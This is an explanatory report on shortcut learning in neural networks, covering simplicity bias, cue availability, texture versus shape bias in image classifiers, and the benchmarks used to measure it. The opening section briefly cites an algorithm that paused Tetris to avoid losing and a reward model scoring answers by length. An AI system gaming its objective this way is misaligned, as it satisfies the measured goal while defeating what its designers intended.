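# Texture, shape and other shortcut features in neural networks, and what internal representations reveal about them

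## Shortcut features and why training produces them

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves a task using a cue its designers did not intend. The network scores well on data where the cue predicts the right answer, and the problem appears only on data where it does not. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped scattered cases under this name: image classifiers that recognised cows by the grass around them, a language model that picked the right line of argument by detecting the word "not", and an algorithm that paused Tetris to avoid losing. The best-studied cases are image classifiers, which take a photo and return a label.

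### Training a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Its designers collect and label photos, then run them through the network. A loss function measures the gap between the network's answers and the labels as a single number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this number, one small batch of photos at a time. The designers hold back some photos as a test set and usually judge the network by its accuracy on them. Nothing in this process specifies how the network should reach its answers.

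The network does the arithmetic in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that the hidden layers compute for a photo are called its activations.

Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across the image, so each filter responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers combine these responses over larger and larger areas. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, at every layer, lets each patch draw information from any other. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a training method that works with either design. It pairs an image network with a text network and trains them on captioned pictures from the web until a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify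 a photo, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow".

### Two rules with the same training error

Suppose a team wants to tell cows from camels and has 500 photos of each. In these photos, 475 cows are on grass and 475 camels are on sand, while the other 25 of each are on the opposite background. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" ignores the animal, but it is right for 95% of new photos from the same source. If the team then pastes every animal onto the other background, the rule is right only for the 5% of animals that started on an unusual background. A rule based on the animal does equally well on both sets.

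Training error may not separate the two rules, even though the background rule gets 50 training photos wrong, because a large network can memorise those 50 exceptions. It then makes no mistakes in training, just as it would with the intended rule, and once the loss is near zero SGD has almost nothing left to correct. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives this as a reason why very large networks are more prone to shortcuts. The memorised exceptions don't help on new photos, so accuracy drops back to 95%. That score doesn't reveal the shortcut, because a network that did look at the animal could also get 95% if it misclassified some blurred and half-hidden animals.

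If a shortcut cue has no exceptions in the data, a test set of the same kind can't show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all fit these pictures perfectly. The network scored well on new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than chance when the experimenters varied the locations.

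### Cue, feature, probe, use

A cue is a property of the input, such as an outline, a surface pattern or the grass behind a cow. A feature is something a network has learned to represent internally, though much of the literature uses "feature" for both. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but is not what the designers meant the network to use. When the behaviour involves values, this report calls it a proxy feature. For example, a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to score an assistant's answers, may use length as a stand-in for quality and give long answers high scores.

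A feature seldom corresponds to a single activation, so researchers often look for a direction, a weighted combination of activations that may represent one feature. The simplest tool for finding a direction is a linear probe. Suppose the team runs its 1,000 photos through the network, records the activations at some layer and trains the probe, a simple classifier, to predict "grass" or "sand" from them. If the probe succeeds on new photos, the layer encodes the background.

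A network can encode the background without using it as a shortcut. Later layers may ignore it, and the network may well encode it only because it has to separate the animal from its surroundings. Information is encoded if someone can read it from the activations, but the network uses it only if changing it changes the output. To test this, the team has to swap the backgrounds, or alter the activations along the direction that encodes them, and see whether the output changes from "cow" to "camel".

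### Who decides what counts as a shortcut

The data do not determine which rule is right. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". In an example from the 2024 survey, a classifier that uses the water in a picture to tell waterbirds from landbirds is taking a shortcut if the task is to identify birds by their anatomy. If the task is to sort photos by habitat, the water is the relevant cue and the bird's anatomy is the spurious one.

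The same survey separates correlations that hold in the world from those that come from how the data was collected. Cows, for example, do stand on grass more often than camels do. A photographer's tag that appears only on horse pictures is an accident of collection, and few people would defend a classifier that reads it. Correlations that hold in the world are harder to judge, because people rely on them too. Geirhos and colleagues note that humans react faster to objects in their expected surroundings. But people's answers suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Using context is therefore not a fault in itself, and calling a cue a shortcut always involves a claim about what the designers wanted.

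### Simple cues

The oldest explanation for why training so often finds the unintended rule when the intended one is also available is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. This bias is usually helpful because it keeps large networks from fitting noise. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines it precisely and shows that it can be extreme.

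Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible by that cue. In their artificial data, the simple cue needs only one piece because positive examples lie on one side and negative examples on the other. For the complex cues, the two classes alternate in bands along a line, so five bands require four pieces and seven bands require six. Each cue predicts the label perfectly on its own. To find out which cues a trained network used, the researchers randomly shuffled the values of selected cues across the test examples and left the other cues unchanged. Shuffling the simple cue lowered the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex cues together had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple cue. The networks could still learn the complex cues, reaching 100% accuracy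 when the simple cue was removed from the data.

The same pattern appeared with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit (zero or one) on top of a small photo (car or truck), and each digit always appeared with the same vehicle. Four standard image networks relied wholly on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when they were the only cue.

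One experiment resembles the cows and camels example, with a simple cue that was right only 95% of the time and several seven-band cues that were always right. The networks still relied on the simple cue, and their test accuracy was about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, higher than the simple cue alone allows, as one would expect if they had memorised most of the exceptions. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data.

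These datasets are deliberately artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as widespread in other datasets. Their shuffling test does show that the network uses the cue, because it changes the cue and measures the effect on the output.

### Predictive cues and available cues

How easily a network learns a cue depends on more than the number of pieces in the decision boundary. A background is no simpler than a bird by that measure, but it fills much more of the image. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates two properties of a cue. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the cue points to the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, which depends on factors such as how strong the signal is, how often it is repeated and how many nonlinear steps it takes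 to recover.

Their test data had two hidden variables, one intended and one shortcut, each mixed into a list of 100 numbers at an adjustable strength. Some reliance on an informative shortcut is sensible, so they counted as bias only the reliance beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier. When the intended variable was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong, the networks relied on the shortcut too much. This bias was greater in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones, which have no nonlinear function between layers.

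Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for very wide two-layer ReLU networks. Write $a$ for the availability of a cue and $\mu$ for the distance at which it separates the two classes, a quantity that grows with predictivity. On their measure of sensitivity, the network depends more on the first cue than on the second when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2 .$$

Availability and separation trade off against each other as a product. By their conversion from separation to predictivity, a cue that is right about 74% of the time but twice as available draws level with one that is right 90% of the time. (The derivation rests on several approximations, so the exact figure matters less than the form of the trade.)

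The experimenters then trained ResNet-18, a common CNN, on photos of birds on land and water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, the network came to depend on it far more than the optimal classifier would. When they shrank the background or removed its colour, the network classified birds on the wrong background more accurately. Many CNNs rely on surface texture more than outline, and this may happen for a similar reason, since a texture fills the whole object.

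Networks can also rely on a highly available cue over a much more predictive one even when people would not notice the available cue. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes networks that depend on a few low-frequency components of an image (its broad, gradual changes), although the many fine-grained components predict the label better. The paper favours gradient starvation as the explanation, meaning that once the network starts to reduce its loss using the easy components, the gradient for learning the others becomes too small for them to catch up.

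### What newer theory changes

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) attributes much of the simplicity bias to the network itself, before any training. The chance that an untrained network computes a given function falls exponentially as the function's complexity increases. SGD may add a further bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace a good part of the effect to the ReLU. They used an outer training loop to design new activation functions for each dataset. For ordinary image classification, the resulting functions were very similar to those already in use, which suggests that the usual bias suits that task. In shortcut cases, changing the activation function changed which cues in the image the network favoured. The bias is therefore partly a design choice, but it is hard to give up because it works so well for ordinary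 image classification.

The claim that linear networks are unbiased needs a correction. Hermann and colleagues had assumed in their proof that the examples of each class lie close together. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped this assumption and treated the data as several clusters, each with some spread. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, a trained linear network gives the direction of cluster $k$ the weight (apart from its sign)

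$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ the distance of its centre from the origin and $\sigma^2$ the average spread. With no spread the share cancels out, and rare clusters count as much as common ones. With $m_k$ and $\sigma^2$ both equal to one, a cluster with 47.5% of the data, like the cows on grass, gets a weight of 0.32, and one with 2.5%, like the cows on sand, gets 0.024. Imbalance alone is enough to produce a shortcut, with no nonlinearity involved.

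The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is roughly the length of the rule plus the bits needed, for every example, to resolve whatever the rule leaves uncertain. In the cow and camel data, the background rule leaves about 0.29 bits per photo uncertain. Suppose the animal rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down, which is another invented number. For 1,000 photos, the background rule needs only 286 extra bits to resolve the labels, so it gives the shorter description. The animal rule gives the shorter one above about 3,500 photos. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with misleading colours, and the dataset sizes at which networks switched cues closely followed the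 predicted ones (a correlation of 0.976).

However, more data does not always remove a shortcut. If the background matched the animal in every photo, relying on it would waste no bits, and no number of such photos would force the network to switch away from it. Marty and colleagues also added complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks with more. Tuning a model for ordinary test accuracy does not remove the shortcut either. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, for linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance on the spurious cue is positive and still rising.

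*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the training process, in the form of a proof. Each input is a list of $d$ entries, all plus or minus one. The label depends on whether the first two entries agree, so neither of them predicts it alone. A third entry, the shortcut, matches the label in most examples. Early in training, the features for both cues grow geometrically, but the shortcut has a head start of a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. SGD also weights each example by how wrong the network still is about it. Once the network confidently classifies the majority correctly using the shortcut, those examples stop contributing and the intended feature hardly grows any more. Accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to zero on the exceptions, after an amount of training that would have been enough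 to learn the intended rule without the shortcut.

The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows, and this condition matters. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found the opposite outcome in small transformers. The models had to say whether the sum of five integers was odd or even, and the shortcut was to use the parity of the largest integer. Among two-layer models with two attention heads (the units that draw information from other positions), none learned the true rule when the shortcut was right half the time, and so worthless, but 77% did when it was right 90% of the time. For one-layer models with a single head, the share fell from 33% to zero. Like LaBonte and Muthukumar, Chou and Hoang start from the fact that examples the shortcut gets right soon stop contributing. In their runs, the exceptions then had roughly 9 to 17 times as much influence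 on the weights as the other examples, and models with a second layer could often use that influence to learn the true rule. They did not intervene to confirm this mechanism. The models also saw the same 1,600 or so exceptions thousands of times, which is probably a large part of why the result differs from the proof.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's own simulations fall in between. When they made the exceptions common enough, the intended feature emerged late in training and overtook the shortcut. Separate groups of neurons carried the two features, and the shortcut never fully disappeared. A probe could presumably still find it even after the network had learned to classify the exceptions correctly.

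## Tests with images whose shape and texture disagree

Before 2018 there were two incompatible accounts of how CNNs recognise objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, call them the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis. According to the shape hypothesis, the usual account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise a car by its parts. According to the texture hypothesis, CNNs rely more on textures than on global shape, the overall form of an object. A texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay the same across an image region, such as elephant skin or a picture crammed with bottles.

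There was some evidence that CNNs rely on shape and some that they rely on texture. Visualisations of deep layers often showed object parts, and in one experiment CNNs grouped objects by shape more than by colour. But CNNs also recognised photos after researchers had scrambled the shapes in them, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and drop the texture.

### Recognition from small patches

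*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested how well a network can classify photos without access to global shape. Its network, called a BagNet, is a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, modified so that each final feature depends on only a small square of the image. A BagNet scores every patch for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard training set of about 1.3 million photos. It then averages the scores over the image and picks the class with the highest average. The positions of the patches don't affect the result, so five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photo of a real bicycle does.

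Networks usually take ImageNet photos at 224 by 224 pixels. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the BagNet had the right class among its top five for 87.6% of test photos. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it reached 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the CNN that made deep learning popular in 2012. A ResNet-50 not restricted to small patches gets 92.9%. Because the BagNet adds up its patch scores, researchers can see which patches produced an answer. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in these photos tend to hold up the fish.

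Small patches therefore contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet. This doesn't show that ordinary CNNs work this way, so Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16, a CNN that isn't restricted to small patches, on images that kept their local patterns but had a scrambled layout. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. In another test, they covered several patches of a photo, one at a time and then together. When the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, the joint effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the separate effects, as it would be in a BagNet. Distant patches interacted more in deeper networks.

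A small image patch can contain local shape (the contours of an object's parts) as well as texture. BagNets, for example, recognised flamingos by their beaks and other animals by their eyes or legs. These results are therefore stronger evidence against reliance on global shape than for reliance on texture.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by testing CNNs and people on black silhouettes and line drawings of objects. The CNNs were much less accurate than people, but they had been trained on photos, so their errors might only reflect unfamiliar input. The researchers needed images that looked more like photos but still separated shape from texture.

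They solved this with cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made these images with style transfer, an algorithm that combines the content of one picture with the style of another. The algorithm represents content by the activations in a CNN's hidden layers, and style by statistics of how those activations vary together. They started with 160 photos of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, spread over 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. All four networks in the study classified all of these originals correctly. They generated five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

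The study consisted of nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials in total. The central comparison used ten of these observers, who each saw all 1,280 images. Each image appeared for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and the observer then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. Geirhos and colleagues mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

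The standard score from this test is the shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of images that the network (or person) assigns to the shape category and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number assigned to the texture category. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. A network trained on Open Images, a different photo collection, showed a similar preference for texture.

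The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, and these can be numerous. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith later trained a ResNet-50 that gave the shape answer for 11.7% of the images and the texture answer for 48.4% (*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2019). Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5%. For the other 39.9% of the images, its answer matched neither the shape nor the texture.

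The images vary shape and texture independently, and the network's answer follows the texture. This shows that the network uses texture, at least on images of this kind.

### Training on stylized images

If texture is enough to classify ImageNet images, the texture bias may come from the dataset. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which style transfer redraws every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Most of the shape survives, but the texture no longer predicts the class. When trained and tested on the stylized version, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 10.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 70.0% on ImageNet, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylized version.

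After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, so its architecture can learn to rely on shape. It also transferred better, with 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photos, while the network trained on ordinary photos got 16.4% on stylized ones. The shape-biased network was also more accurate on images with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, but not on blurred images.

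On ordinary photos, its first choice was correct 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both datasets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet alone raised accuracy to 76.7%.

### Where the bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause of the texture bias in training on ordinary photos. To test whether shape is harder for a CNN to learn, they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture disagreed, using either the shape or the texture as the correct label. Of their three datasets, the one with large letters built from small copies of another letter gave the cleanest comparison, because the best possible accuracy was the same for both tasks. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and less time to learn the large letter than the small ones.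 This suggests that the bias comes from training on ImageNet.

One cause of texture bias is random cropping. To add variety, standard training takes a random piece of each photo, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. The piece seldom contains an object's whole outline but usually contains plenty of its texture. Training with central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% and also raised it in three other networks, but all four lost accuracy on ImageNet.

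They then altered the appearance of the training photos. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
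| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the photo | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied to more photos | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled and texture answers halved, while their sum stayed near 60%, so the shape ratio rose partly because the network recognised more shapes. Its accuracy on human-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. Colour distortion and blur did not reduce ImageNet accuracy. Most of the loss came with the larger crops and the steps after them.

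Other parts of the design mattered less. A network that used attention, the main operation in transformers, instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, against 23.2% for a matched CNN. CORnet-S, which is modeled on the primate visual system, scored 20.3%. SimCLR, which trains without labels by matching altered copies of the same photo, reached 37.0%, but a network trained on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%. A linear probe could decode shape from the hidden layers of even the texture-biased networks.

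More recent work still treats the bias as something training can change. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, in a cue-conflict test built from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, networks trained with language guidance rely much more on shape than standard networks do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) changes the training images to follow how human vision develops. It reports the median shape bias across categories, so its scores are not directly comparable with scores pooled over all images.

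### Texture in the background

Style transfer covers the whole image with texture, including the background, while the object takes up only part of it. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, suspected that this determined the test results. They borrowed a test from child psychology that uses three images: an anchor, an image with the same shape and an image with the same texture. The network counts as preferring whichever match produces activations more similar to the anchor's.

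On the original cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 matched images by shape rather than texture only 2% of the time. When Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background to white in steps, the share of shape matches rose in every model. With a fully white background, the vision transformers reached 70–80%, and a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, came close to 100%. The ordinary ResNet-50 matched by shape only slightly more often than by texture.

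Some of this evidence should be discounted, since an untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape quite strongly, probably because an object and its shape match covered exactly the same pixels. The trained models still preferred shape when the researchers moved the objects to random positions. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, however, the preference was weaker, and several models preferred texture when the objects were large. Similarity between activations shows only what a network encodes, not what it uses to classify images, but Tartaglini and colleagues found much the same pattern when the label-trained models classified the faded images in the usual way.

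Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, kept the original scoring and changed only the images. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% on the original images. Masking the background in white raised this to 66.3%, and also shrinking the object to half its width and height raised it to 87.7%. Shrinking an object this way leaves a quarter of its textured area but half the length of its contours, which strengthens shape relative to texture.

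They propose that a CNN favours whichever cue has the stronger signal. To test this, they trained small networks on artificial images that combined colours, shapes and textures, then tested them on images in which these cues conflicted. The networks favoured cues that covered more pixels, whatever their type, and swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest cues reversed the ranking. Cues had less influence when they varied more within a class or were absent from some of its images. This resembles the trade-off between availability and predictivity that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues derived.

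Geirhos and colleagues had already tested a white background in a control experiment with silhouettes filled with texture. The texture bias shrank but did not reverse. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, which style transfer preserves but filled silhouettes lack.

Despite these objections, people and CNNs still differ, since the people saw the same texture-covered images and nearly always chose the shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the icons, which depicted shapes, may have encouraged them to do so. But 22% is no longer a reasonable measure of how much ResNet-50 relies on shape in ordinary photos, because changing the images moved the score from 21% to 88% without any change to the network.

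### A ranking in place of a ratio

Shape bias is a ratio, so networks with very different accuracy can get the same score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compare a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right with one that gets 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first recognises almost nothing. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at textures, with no improvement on shapes.

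Kim and colleagues also checked whether people can recognise the two cues in the original images. Their 22 raters named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Raters also agreed with each other more about shape, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73 compared with 0.29 for texture (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If people can't tell what a texture is supposed to be, their shape answers reflect a preference less than they appear to. CNNs still gave the texture answer more often.

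A third complaint is that the test ignores any label outside its 16 categories. If a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test discards "rabbit" and counts the network as having recognised a cat. Across the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested, average accuracy on shapes fell from 20% with restricted labels to 4% with all labels, and accuracy on textures fell from 30% to 21%.

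Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes and presents shape and texture separately. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock. For these, the software isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. For these, the software cuts patches from the object's interior and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

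The score comes from a ranking over all of the network's labels. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$, the network's sensitivity to a cue is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

taken over the $N$ images that show this cue. A correct first choice adds 1, a correct second choice adds 1/2, and a correct label in hundredth place adds 1/100. With ranks of 1, 2 and 100 on three images, the sensitivity would be 0.50. Kim and colleagues also compute a shape preference by dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities, but they report the separate values alongside it.

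The two benchmarks can disagree sharply:

| Network | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylized photos | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| The same, then fine-tuned on ordinary photos | 22.9% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
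| CMT-B, a mix of CNN and transformer | 29.9% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Standard ResNet-50, the usual example of a texture-biased network, is about equally sensitive to shape and texture. This fits the results of a suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, which weakens one cue at a time in ordinary images. The shape-bias ratio can hide poor recognition of both cues. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors, appears to make ResNet-50 strongly shape-biased on cue-conflict images, but the resulting network is worse than the standard one at recognising both shape and texture. Conversely, CMT-B has the highest shape sensitivity in the table but a shape bias of only 30%.

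The fourth row concerns the network given the stylized training described above. Fine-tuning on ordinary photos made it slightly more accurate than the standard network, but its shape bias fell almost to the standard network's level. Measured by shape sensitivity, however, it kept most of its gain.

Kim and colleagues also tested larger models, using three versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and three of DINOv2, which learns from images alone. All six preferred shape on REFINED-BIAS, but the cue-conflict images gave a statistically clear result for only one of the three OpenCLIP models. In both families, models more sensitive to shape and texture were also more accurate on ImageNet. The benchmarks disagreed again when the researchers stored ResNet weights with fewer and fewer bits. Accuracy fell, as did sensitivity to shape and texture, while shape bias on cue-conflict images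 rose.

REFINED-BIAS does not show whether shape or texture decides a network's answer when a photo contains both cues, because its images contain no conflict between them and its two scores come from different classes. A network that recognises an hourglass from its outline and a strawberry from its surface can use both cues, but it could have a sensitivity of 0.9 for each and still classify most photos by texture. A conflict test with better images remains a more direct way to find out which cue decides.

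The validation is also somewhat circular. Kim and colleagues treat it as evidence for the benchmark that training methods meant to encourage shape raise the measured shape preference and adversarial training does not. This assumes that they already know what these methods do. The results also depend heavily on the choice of classes. On classes with less distinctive shapes and textures, none of the methods meant to encourage shape had a statistically significant effect.

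### Vision-language models

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network to a large language model, so that users can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the original cue-conflict images to a wide range of these models and asked "Which option best describes the image?", with the 16 categories as options. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. All the models scored well above ResNet-50 (22%) and far below people (96%). Most also scored above CLIP (about 60%), which many of them use as their image network. Asking for a short description instead of a choice made little difference on average.

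The language model affects a vision-language model's shape bias, which could be up to 7.4 points higher or up to 9.5 points lower than that of its own image network. In the models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 17.7% of cases. The image network passes information about both cues to the language model, which then discards nearly all the information about one of them.

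Users can shift a model's balance between shape and texture by changing the prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for effective prompts and moved one model's shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little change in accuracy. People respond to instructions to a similar extent. Observers whom Geirhos and colleagues told to ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70%.

These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, and are open to the same objections about the images. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and InternVL3.5, on seven conflicts other than shape against texture. Their results do not update the scores above, but they show how much such preferences differ between models. When an image of one object had the name of another written across it, the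 smallest Qwen3.5 model chose the pictured object 29.4% of the time and the largest 96.5%.

The conflict in this set most similar to shape against texture is between coarse and fine detail. Each image combines the broad, gradual changes of one photo with the sharp detail of another. People chose the coarse content 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. The researchers tried to steer four models with prompts. An instruction to read the written word raised the share of such answers above 98% in all four, but with instructions to use coarse or fine detail, the share of answers that followed the instruction never exceeded 68%. Linear probes at their best layer identified the objects in the coarse and fine detail with at most 72% accuracy, compared with 96–99% for pictured objects and written words, so the language model may not receive enough information to follow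 the instruction.

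## Tests that remove one cue at a time

A cue-conflict image shows which cue prevails when shape and texture point to different classes. In ordinary photos they usually point to the same class, so the outcome of a conflict may reveal little about how much a network depends on either cue there. Suppose a network adds up evidence, and texture counts for three points and outline for two. A cat with elephant skin gets three points for "elephant" and two for "cat". Texture decides every such conflict, so the network's shape bias is 0%. In an ordinary photo of a cat, "cat" gets all five points. Smoothing away the fur leaves the two points from the outline, which are still enough, so the network loses no accuracy without texture.

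*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes preference, which is the cue a network follows when cues conflict, from reliance, which is how much it depends on a cue in ordinary images. The paper measures reliance with a suppression test, which weakens one cue in ordinary photos and records the share of its original accuracy that the network keeps. A large loss shows that the network uses the cue, provided the operation damaged little else. A small loss is harder to interpret, because another cue may replace the weakened one. The network in the example gets three of its five points from texture, but the outline is enough to replace it.

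### Shuffling, smoothing and greyscale

Burgert and colleagues suppress shape by patch shuffling, which cuts a photo into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. In a 3 by 3 grid, each square is about 75 pixels wide and often contains a whole part of the object, so shuffling mostly destroys global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also cuts through the parts and destroys much of the local shape. They suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving most weight to those of similar colour. This flattens fur or grass but keeps strong edges sharp, because pixels across an edge differ in colour and get little weight. They remove colour by converting the photo to greyscale.

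They checked these operations with simple image statistics. Their texture score combines local variation in brightness with the amount of fine detail, and their shape score compares the altered image's edges with those of the original photo.

| Operation | Texture score left | Shape score left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Patch shuffling, 6 by 6 | 100% | 18% |
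| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 100% | 29% |

By these scores, the bilateral filter leaves half of the texture while shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so shuffling suppresses its cue more strongly.

The main experiment used 800 photos, 50 in each of 16 categories. Most were the photos that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photo, either the original or one with global shape, local shape, texture or colour removed. The photo appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. Participants then chose a category name from an alphabetical grid or clicked "not clear". The grid did not use the shape icons that may have influenced people in the cue-conflict experiment.

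| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
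| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

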